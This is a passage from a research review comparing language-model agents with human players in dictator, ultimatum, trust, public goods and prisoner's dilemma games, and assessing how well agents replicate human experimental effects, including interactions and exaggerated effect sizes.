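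Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, measured this gap in ten models. They followed a 2011 ultimatum experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made very large stakes affordable. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from under two to about 1,600 hours' pay. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and wrote a matching dictator game. Each model answered 150 times in each condition. The averages below give each of the five stakes equal weight.

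| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in ultimatum game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3% | 19% | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | +10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | −11 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | −30 |

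(The paper's text and its appendix give different version numbers for Claude Opus and GPT-5.1.)

Five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject the offer. People do the same. Claude Opus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, so their ultimatum offers were almost entirely strategic. GPT-5.1's offers differed between the games by about as much as people's do, but it gave more than people in both. The other five models gave more, on average, in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five don't understand the difference between the two games.

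The instructions may also explain GPT-4's pattern. Andersen and colleagues wanted to study how responders treat low offers, so their instructions included a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything and that a proposer should therefore offer the minimum. Their human proposers offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure. Polachek and colleagues kept this text. Their dictator instructions also recommend giving the minimum, but more briefly. A model that gives half by default but follows a long argument when the prompt contains one would produce GPT-4's pattern. Every prompt also began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, so these were not quite default agents.

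The human offers fell steadily with the stake, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000, although only 24 proposers played for the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, and they started at 6%. Other models' offers rose and fell. Claude Opus, for example, offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. In regressions that also included a second version of the prompt, a tenfold increase in the stake lowered human offers by about 4.6 percentage points and any model's offers by at most about 2.4. Araujo and Uhlig found much larger drops with their short prompts, so it is hard to say how sensitive models are to stakes in general.

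Wealth had the opposite pattern, affecting the models' offers but not people's. Some villagers had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, and this made no significant difference to their offers. Polachek and colleagues told the agents that they had either 0 or 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered less when they had the money. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered about 15 points less, while Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 offered 1 to 2 points less. A researcher who piloted this experiment with GPT-4 would have predicted a large wealth effect that the villagers didn't show.

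*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) gives a purer measure of generosity, from ten openly available models that played a dictator game without advice about the minimum. Most gave close to half, at least when the prompt cast them as the dictator. Gemma 3 gave nothing in every version, and Llama 4 Maverick gave little or nothing. The size of the pot made no real difference. Cook and colleagues then fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt model. The estimated dislike of being ahead (Fehr and Schmidt's *b*) was about 0.2 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the others, not counting Gemma 3, whose answers never varied. Any value above one half predicts an equal split. A value above 1 would mean that a player destroys their own money just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. Even so, the estimates show how strongly most of these models keep to the equal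 split.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also found that agents often strongly prefer fairness, but that the system prompt significantly affects this preference.

### Trust

In the trust game, an investor may also have two motives for sending money: they expect some of it back, or they want the other player to have it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, separated the two by comparing the trust game with a version in which the experimenter still triples the money but the other player can't return any. Each agent had one of 53 personas with a name, age, job and background, so these were not default agents, but the personas included no instruction about how much to trust.

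People sent $6.00 of their $10 in the trust game and $3.60 when the recipient could not send any money back. GPT-4 sent a similar amount in the trust game, $6.90, but still sent $6.30 when it could get nothing back. Like people, it sent more in the trust game, but the difference was only 60 cents, compared with $2.40 for people. Most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 was a willingness to give money away. Smaller models, such as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, did not send more when they could get something back.

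In another comparison, the agents chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better result, which depended on either another person's decision or a gamble. Among people, 54% took the risk when it depended on a person and 29% when it was a gamble. For GPT-4 the figures were 72% and 21%, a gap about twice as large. The paper describes GPT-4 as highly aligned with human trust behaviour, which is fair for the direction of these effects but not for their size.

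In later studies, agents behaved less like people. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that investors mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Llama 3.1 model without a persona. It gave away 46% as a dictator but invested only 16% in the trust game, where sending money would have helped the other player and might have earned a profit. People, by contrast, invest a larger share than they give away.

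Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity under a generous and a selfish persona in the dictator game, and used the difference to build an adjustment they could add to or subtract from that activity. Adding it to a model with no persona raised investment in the trust game from 16% to 43%, and subtracting it lowered investment to 3%. The adjustment barely changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it was not simply raising or lowering every number the model gave. The model evidently uses some of the same internal processes in both games, even though its default choices in them differ so much.

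### Does training for helpfulness make agents generous?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant, often by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing them. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that this second stage may make some models too polite, so that they give money away. Cook and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained to please may choose the option that looks fair over the one that earns it more money. Both explanations are conjectures, since neither paper compared a model's offers before and after this training.

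Assistant training alone is not enough to make an agent generous. GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick all had it, yet they are nearly selfish, and Gemma 3 gives nothing.

One possible explanation is that these models learned to help the user, who is not the stranger in the game, but this predicts very little until someone specifies whom the model has learned to help, and how. It fits Llama 3.3 well, which gave away 68% of the money when playing for itself but advised human users to keep most of it. It could also fit GPT-5 mini, which offered only 7%, because low offers are the textbook answer to the problem and giving that answer could count as helpful.

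*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) offers another possible explanation. It found that larger models proposed fairer splits, and suggested that they may be better at picking up the examples of fair dealing in their training text. If so, the equal split could already be present in the base model.

Training in step-by-step reasoning may instead make models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o. Cook and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, between the standard version of Microsoft's Phi 4 and two versions with extra training in reasoning. When the prompt addressed the model directly as the dictator, standard Phi 4 gave about 54% and the reasoning versions gave about 36% and 34%. Reasoning training can't fully explain the differences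 between models either, because Gemma 3 gave nothing even though it is not a specialised reasoning model.

The most direct test would run the same dictator game on a base model and on the assistant made from it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, assembled 120 such pairs. They read the probabilities each model assigned to the possible moves, which avoids the problem that base models often continue a text instead of answering it. However, they measured how well the models predict human choices, not how much the models give. Base models predicted better in games of several rounds, while assistant models predicted better in one-shot games with two options per player. In those one-shot games, the assistants' predictions were also closer to equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. A general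 push towards generosity would look different, but none of these games involved freely dividing a sum of money.

With the same method, a researcher could measure the probability of every possible gift in the dictator game. If the base model's gifts varied widely and the assistant mostly gave half, the second stage of training would be responsible for the difference. If the base model already favoured half, the text it learned from would be the better explanation. The dictator game suits this test better than the ultimatum game, where offers could rise simply because the model had become better at anticipating rejection.

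A second kind of test changes what a model learns and holds the rest of the training fixed. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the same model on matched sets of about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played the trust game with $10. For the open model OLMo 3.1, the copy trained on documents about mostly helpful users sent a stranger $3.40, and the copy trained on documents about mostly exploitative users sent $1.10. The model sent $2.30 before the extra training.

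Training an agent on text about people can therefore change how much it sends, even without rewarding it for being polite. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, the two copies ranked in the same order, but both sent more than the original, so some of the change came from the extra training itself rather than the content of the text. Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator game with Qwen. The copy trained on helpful users gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant, but the other copy's giving varied considerably between training runs, so the evidence for an effect on pure generosity is weaker than the evidence for an effect on trust.

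## Cooperation over repeated rounds

Agents have reproduced several human results in the public goods game, where each player earns more by keeping their money but the group earns more when players put it in a common pot. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) reran three published experiments with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each game lasted one round, in which three or four agents took turns entering a simulated side room to tell a moderator agent how much they wanted to contribute. The pot then grew by a factor of 1.6, and the players shared it equally.

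The first experiment changed only the game's name. In the human version, the 100 participants contributed 60% of their endowment to the "Teamwork Game" and 40% to the "Taxation Game". The name made a larger difference to the agents' contributions, which were significantly above 60% under the first name and significantly below 40% under the second.

The second experiment compared visible and hidden contributions. A review of 71 human studies found that visibility raises contributions by about 6% of the endowment. The agents contributed about 60% when others could see the amount and 35% when they could not, a gap of 25 points. Sreedhar and colleagues had the agents take turns and announce their contributions in the shared game room, so later agents could hear what earlier ones gave before choosing. This may explain part of the gap.

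In the third experiment, players had $20, $50 or $80, and the others in their group had either the same amount or different amounts. Human players with $80 contributed less in unequal groups, while those with $20 or $50 contributed about the same in both. Agents with $80 contributed 63% in equal groups and 44% in unequal ones, but with few games of each kind, this drop was significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Contributions fell from 48% to 42% for agents with $50 and from 39% to 35% for those with $20, and neither drop was significant.

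GPT-4o-mini could have learned these results in training, so Sreedhar and colleagues also tried a manipulation that, as far as they knew, nobody had used in this game. They took it from a 2013 experiment on a different game, where people were more generous after reading sentences about unity, such as "we are family", than after sentences such as "I want to profit". The agents contributed about 65% after the unity sentences and 30% after the profit sentences. They were therefore unlikely to be repeating a published public goods result, although the direction of the effect is easy to guess from the sentences.

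Another test ran for five rounds. The four agents in each group played the same game, but two were told it was the "Teamwork Game" and two the "Taxation Game". The first pair's contributions fell from 75% to 55%, and the second pair's rose from 30% to 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the effect of the name fades with time, as a similar effect does among people in price-competition games. But all four agents learned the outcome of each round, so they may have been adjusting to one another. The group's average changed little, from 52.5% to 50%, whereas human contributions usually decline.

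### Twelve models over ten rounds

Bin Tareaf tested for that decline in SILICA, a benchmark that compares groups of agents with published human results. It covers twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on one consumer graphics card. The public goods game uses Fehr and Gächter's parameters, and both it and the prisoner's dilemma last ten rounds. Agents play against copies of the same model, and most models played each game 30 times.

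| Model | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human benchmark* | *50%* | *15%* | *20–50%* |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% | 100% |
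| Phi3-mini | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% | 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 97% | 94% |
| R1-7B | too few runs | too few runs | 73% |

(The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters. R1-7B is a small reasoning model.)

Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten points of the human first-round contribution, the margin Bin Tareaf set in advance, but none came that close to the human contribution in the last round. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three never changed. Only Qwen3-32B declined, and it started at 15%, the level people reach in the last round.

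The first-round matches may not mean much, because half of the endowment is also the obvious middle of the scale. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first round of every run, and Qwen2.5-7B passed with 40%, at the edge of the margin.

None of the twelve models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%, and cooperation declined over the rounds in only three of them. That range may be too low for a repeated game with the same partner, since people with a fixed partner cooperated 56% of the time in one experiment of 100 rounds. R1-7B came closest to the range, but its rate was still well above 56%.

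### Why human contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline in human contributions to people matching what others contribute but aiming slightly lower. Suppose each player contributes four-fifths of the previous round's average. A group that starts by contributing 48% of its endowment will contribute 38% in the second round, 31% in the third and 6% in the tenth, even though nobody has become more selfish.

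Bin Tareaf ran a simple conditional-cooperator program, with no language model in it, in the same public goods game. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, within ten percentage points of the human benchmark for the last round. Another simple program, which learns to repeat moves that have earned high payoffs, cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. That rate is within the human range, whereas the rates of all twelve language models were outside it.

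At least one model does adjust its contribution to what the other players give. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied six sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same kind of public goods game. Agents said how much they would contribute if the other three players each put in a stated amount, from 0 to 20 tokens. For each extra token from the others, the 32B model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. Smaller models responded less.

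But when the agents played ten rounds, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. In the human data that Teo used, average contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

Teo explains this with level-k reasoning, in which a player reasons a limited number of steps about what the others will do. On this account, a model picks a level that suits the general type of game and keeps to it, without revising its expectations as the rounds go by. The 32B model's behaviour fits this explanation. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, so it took some account of the game's length. But telling it that it was in the final round made a difference at only one temperature.

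A simpler possibility is that agents respond to others exactly as strongly as people do, but their contributions may not decline because they are willing to give a few tokens even to a group of free-riders. Suppose each player contributes *c* + *s* × (the others' average), where *s* is the response Teo measured and *c* is what the player gives when the others give nothing. Contributions then settle at *c*/(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 6, then 3.6, and on towards zero. With the same *s* and *c* = 4, they stay at 10 indefinitely.

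The make-up of the groups also affects cooperation. If four copies of a model all start with the same contribution, none contributes less than the average, so none has a reason to cut back. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) mixed two models in groups of four for ten rounds of an all-or-nothing public goods game. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o contained almost no free-riders and kept cooperating at a very high rate. In groups with two GPT-4o agents and two agents based on the reasoning model o1, GPT-4o started with a cooperation rate of 95% and o1 with 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less in reaction to the free-riders, while o1 cooperated more, and the group's overall rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

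Random variation between copies may sometimes be enough to start a decline in cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in three-agent groups began at around 40% to 60% and fell over ten rounds, often faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The paper's explanation is that one agent occasionally free-rides early by chance, and that the models respond more pessimistically to this in Vietnamese. In SILICA's version of the game, however, cooperation does not decline with most models.

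### Punishment and reward

The option to punish keeps contributions high in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. Bin Tareaf let agents reduce one another's earnings after each round, spending 1 point for every 3 they removed. Last-round contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of the endowment. They fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished anyone. Punishment may not have caused the fall, because agents may also punish more when contributions are already dropping. Models that contributed nearly everything without punishment, such as Gemma2-9B, could hardly have contributed more with it.

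Teo found a much smaller effect in the same direction. With punishment available, last-round contributions were lower at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.3 of the 20 tokens. For comparison, Teo gives an increase of about 12 tokens for humans.

Teo also found that in three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. Some people also punish high contributors, sometimes in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the agents' choices, since the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted the punishment it dealt out in the next. The 32B model mostly punished low contributors. Teo treats these results as tentative because the pattern also shifted with the wording of the prompt.

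Larger models can reach human levels of cooperation when allowed to reward as well as punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay one token to give another player one token or take three away.

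Agents based on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people, and like people, nearly all of them chose the group with sanctions. But people punished more often than they rewarded, with 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. A reward moves a token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing, whereas each punishment takes four tokens out of the group. The match in contributions is therefore no reason to trust Llama's predictions about an institution that relies on punishment alone.

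### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the four standard models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its groups eventually stopped contributing.

Li and Shirado compared standard and reasoning models from the same four companies. In each of 100 trials per model, the agents played a single round and either contributed everything or kept everything.

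| Developer | Standard model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | the same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Two models from one company can differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed how GPT-4o reached a decision. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% when they had it work through five or six steps before deciding. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that reasoning lowers GPT-4o's cooperation in a one-round game, where a player earns the most by keeping the money.

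It is less clear that reasoning has this effect in general. Claude barely changed. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at the low, medium and high settings, although they could afford only one run at the high setting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested two further pairs, mostly in repeated games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking differed by half a percentage point. Some reasoning models free-ride far more than their standard versions, but others hardly differ, so researchers can't assume either result for a new model.

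### Cooperation in larger models

Affonso's comparison covers 25 models from seven developers, some much larger than Bin Tareaf could run. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini (38.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 39%), cooperated at rates within SILICA's human range, so Bin Tareaf's result of none out of twelve doesn't hold for language models generally.

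Affonso found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability. But cooperation also varies between versions from the same developer, so a replication that works with one version may fail with the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

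Some of Affonso's other comparisons are less reliable. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, but the nine frontier models played only fixed programs, and only once in each condition. Claude Sonnet and Opus, in the frontier group, cooperated about 30 points more often than Claude Haiku, in the other group. Affonso attributes this to their greater capability, but the difference in opponents could also explain it.

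Players in a ten-round game know that nobody can punish them for defecting in the last round, and according to Affonso, human cooperation usually drops to between 10% and 20% by then. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and defected every time in the last round. Neither pattern closely resembles human play. Much of Claude's decline may be a response to its opponents' defections, because it cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a partner had defected.

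Other models are even less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving, it returned to cooperation in the third round. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly unforgiving in Affonso's games, cooperating 84% of the time after cooperation and 0.3% after defection. These models are extreme conditional cooperators, which can keep cooperating for many rounds with a partner that never defects but can stop at once after a single defection. In human groups, cooperation usually declines gradually.

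### Model size, game or method

The most favourable result comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), which used 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. *R* was 10 and *P* was 5 in every game, while *S* and *T* varied, so only 25 were prisoner's dilemmas. In some of the others, cooperating was the better choice whatever the other player did.

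Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more in the games where people cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.89 across games. Qwen2.5-7B came closer to the equilibrium for selfish players, with a correlation of 0.93. The models differ less than these two correlations imply, because people's choices often match the equilibrium. Qwen's correlation with the human results was 0.79.

Bin Tareaf's results for the same two models look very different. Llama cooperated in 94% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen in all of them, although defection is the equilibrium. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested both models and three other small ones in games of 100 rounds, and Qwen again cooperated in every round.

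People in the experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partner kept changing. None of the five models showed a drop like this. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Microsoft's Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. However, the changing-partner condition differed slightly from the human one because each agent with a memory played against an agent without one.

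Model size can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B looks selfish in one study and completely cooperative in two others, because all three used the same model. Size doesn't have a consistent effect within SILICA either. Last-round public goods contributions fall from 100% to 0% as Qwen3 models get larger, but rise from 48% to 79% from the smaller Qwen2.5 model to the larger one.

The difference between one-shot and repeated games probably explains part of the disagreement. A player who defects in a repeated game may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds, which is not a concern in a one-shot game. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed that their models tended to cooperate to influence future rounds that did not exist, and rewrote the prompt to stress that there was only one round.

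The method of collecting answers also matters a great deal. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random across the 121 games. With the same model and games, the human pattern became clear only after they had Llama reason through the payoffs in writing and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. Bin Tareaf asked for a single structured move by default, and found that instructing Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

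The studies also define agreement differently. A correlation across games measures whether agents cooperate more in the games where people do, but it would still be 1 if a model cooperated 20 points less than people in every game. Llama cooperated 40% of the time on average, reasonably close to the 48% for people. Neither the correlation nor the average describes individual players. In the Barcelona experiment, about 17% of people cooperated in every game and 30% cooperated only when doing so could not leave them behind the other player. A group of agents can match the human average without having the same mix of players. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) examines this distinction by rerunning a human experiment on networks of players.

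A researcher could separate these explanations by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same payoffs in one-shot and repeated games, with short and long answers in each. For now, the exact levels of cooperation in any of these studies are hard to rely on. Bin Tareaf and Teo ran nearly identical public goods games on Qwen2.5-7B, and its last-round contribution was 48% of the endowment in one and 78% in the other. Both are far above the 15% that people contribute by the last round.

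## Interaction effects and exaggerated effect sizes

Differences between conditions may still be informative when exact levels are unreliable. A researcher may only need to know whether a change in the rules makes people more generous, or whether it does so only in some circumstances. The second question is about an interaction effect, and agents match human interaction effects less often than human main effects. They also tend to react too strongly to whatever the researcher changes.

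### An interaction in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, in which the model played for itself or advised a human, provide a simple example. Araujo and Uhlig fitted a regression, which here starts from the offer between two AIs and adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points for each change. For the small DeepSeek model dividing $10, it gives these offers:

| Proposer | Responder | Calculation | Share offered |
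|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 36.85 | 36.85% |
| Human | AI | 36.85 − 20 | 16.85% |
| AI | Human | 36.85 + 20 | 56.85% |
| Human | Human | 36.85 − 20 + 20 + 16.63 | 53.48% |

If the effects of the two changes added up, they would cancel out, and the offer between two humans would be 36.85% again. The actual offer is 16.63 points higher, and this difference is the interaction effect. Put another way, replacing an AI responder with a human one raises the offer by 20 points when DeepSeek plays for itself and by 36.63 points when it advises a human.

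Araujo and Uhlig also fitted a regression without an interaction term. It describes four offers with only three coefficients, so it gets all of them slightly wrong. For two humans, it gives 33.60 − 12.80 + 27.20 = 48%, more than five points too low.

Even the regression with the interaction term assumes the changes are the same at every stake. When Araujo and Uhlig dropped this assumption, DeepSeek's interaction effect at $10 grew to 43 points. It then shrank by about 17 points with each tenfold increase in the stake and was slightly negative at $10,000. Almost all of this decline comes from the games between two AIs, where the fitted offer fell from 54% of the stake at $10 to 6% at $10,000. The other three fitted offers changed by less than four points.

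The direction of the interaction also differs between models:

| Model | Interaction, assumed equal at every stake | Interaction at $10, allowed to vary with the stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | +16.6 | +43.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +36.4 | −27.7 |
| Gemma 3 | −32.2 | +38.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −7.9 | −8.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −14.5 | −20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | −31.1 | −28.0 |

For Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, even the sign of the interaction depends on the regression. Part of Llama 3.3's interaction may also come from the limits of the scale. In the first regression, adding the two separate effects to the starting offer gives 101.70 − 91.38 − 21.65 = −11%. Offers can't go below 0%, so some positive interaction was inevitable.

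These games had no human players, so they can't show which sign is right. But a researcher who piloted such a design on one model could get a clear result that would reverse with another model.

### Testing 156 experiments on three models

The largest comparison of this kind with human results comes from psychology and management. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024, revised 2025), Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 scenario experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In a scenario experiment, participants read about an invented situation and report how they would react, and the researchers vary details of the text between groups. The experiments had appeared in five leading journals over the previous decade, according to *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, a Tsinghua University feature on the project. Li explained there that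 participants don't need personal experience of an invented situation, so a model might be able to respond to one too.

The researchers gave each model the original materials and analysed its answers much as the original authors had analysed people's. The models sometimes misunderstood familiar social concepts or gave identical answers in every run, so the researchers added explanations, highlighted information the models had missed, and set constraints to simulate a more varied population. In total, they ran nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 tests of interaction effects.

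The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interaction effects. Their effects were also two to three times as large as those in the human studies. Cui and colleagues measured this on the Fisher *z* scale, which stretches a correlation *r* so that its statistical error depends only on the sample size:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

On this scale, doubling a human correlation of 0.20 gives 0.38, and tripling it gives 0.54. The manipulation would then seem to explain between 15% and 29% of the variation in responses instead of 4%.

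An error of this size matters when a researcher uses agents to plan a human study. If the true correlation is 0.20, the study needs about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If a pilot with agents suggested a correlation of 0.38, the researcher would calculate that only 51 people were needed, and a study of that size would have about a 29% chance of detecting the true correlation.

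When the human studies found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases, nearly as often as they reproduced the main effects that people did show. The comparison is rough because reproducing an effect also requires getting its direction right. Still, a significant result from agents is evidently very weak evidence that people would show the effect at all.

Cui and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, which is that agents produce less noisy data and so may detect real effects that the human studies were too small to find. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about a supply-chain game, in which each player orders stock from the next. Studies have had mixed results on whether sharing information makes people's orders steadier, but it did so significantly in every group of agents.

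Some of the human null results are probably real effects that the studies missed. But agents would also look more sensitive than people if they reacted to every change, and only larger human studies could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the colour of a shop's sign, and count how often agents react to it.

The models did significantly worse on studies involving race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University, they tended to give ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to the safeguards companies build into their models, which is plausible, but the project didn't test it.

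These replication rates do not carry over directly to games played for money, because a reader who rates a fictional manager's fairness has no payoffs to calculate and no other player to anticipate. Agents do exaggerate effects in some games. In the public goods experiments, the name of the game and the visibility of contributions affected agents more than people. However, GPT-4 reacted less than people did to whether a trustee could return any money, and the models in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games reacted less to the stakes. The problem of testing significance with nearly identical answers applies to any experiment, with or without money.

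### Why agents exaggerate some effects and miss others

The best-supported explanation for the inflated statistics is that agents' answers vary too little, which increases any effect size measured relative to their spread. Suppose a rule change raises the average offer by 4 points among both people and agents. If the standard deviation of offers is 20 points for people and 5 for agents, the effect size is 0.2 for people and 0.8 for agents. With 100 participants in each group, the difference is highly significant for agents but not significant for people.

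In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), the researchers ran each prompt 190 times and counted every run as a separate participant. Every interaction was statistically significant, with test statistics far higher than those in the human study, but each explained only a tiny part of the total variation in answers. The researchers suggest that low variability within the groups produced this combination.

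Giving agents different personas increases the variation. In a pilot study in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier gave agents demographic and psychological profiles, which made the variance of their answers 2.4 times as large and the standard deviation about 1.55 times as large. If personas didn't change the difference between conditions, they would shrink an effect that had been two to three times the human size to between 1.3 and 1.9 times.

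Low variation in the agents' responses can't explain all of the exaggerated effect sizes, because agents sometimes exaggerate the raw difference between conditions too, as they did when contributions were visible in the public goods game. More variation would shrink the standardized effect size, but it wouldn't change that raw difference.

Another possible cause is that agents give too much weight to the most conspicuous detail in the prompt. The manipulated sentence stands out in the short text an agent receives, whereas a person may skim the scenario, think about something else or doubt that it is realistic. Cui and colleagues may have strengthened this tendency by highlighting information for the models. An agent that attends mainly to one feature would also miss interactions, which require it to consider two features together.

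This explanation is still a conjecture. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made small changes to the wording of psychological test items that greatly altered their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that models can miss a detail that people find important, but the study didn't test whether they fail to combine two details. Araujo and Uhlig's results count against the simplest version of the explanation, because their models produced large interactions.

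A third explanation is that a single model can't represent several types of people at once. Consider two invented types of player who divide a sum of money, with the recipient either able or unable to reject the offer. Selfish players offer 40% if the recipient can reject and nothing otherwise. Image-conscious players offer half when others can see their choice, but behave like selfish players when it is hidden. If the population contains equal numbers of both, the average offers are as follows:

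| Choice | Recipient can reject | Selfish | Image-conscious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | no | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visible | yes | 40% | 50% | 45% |
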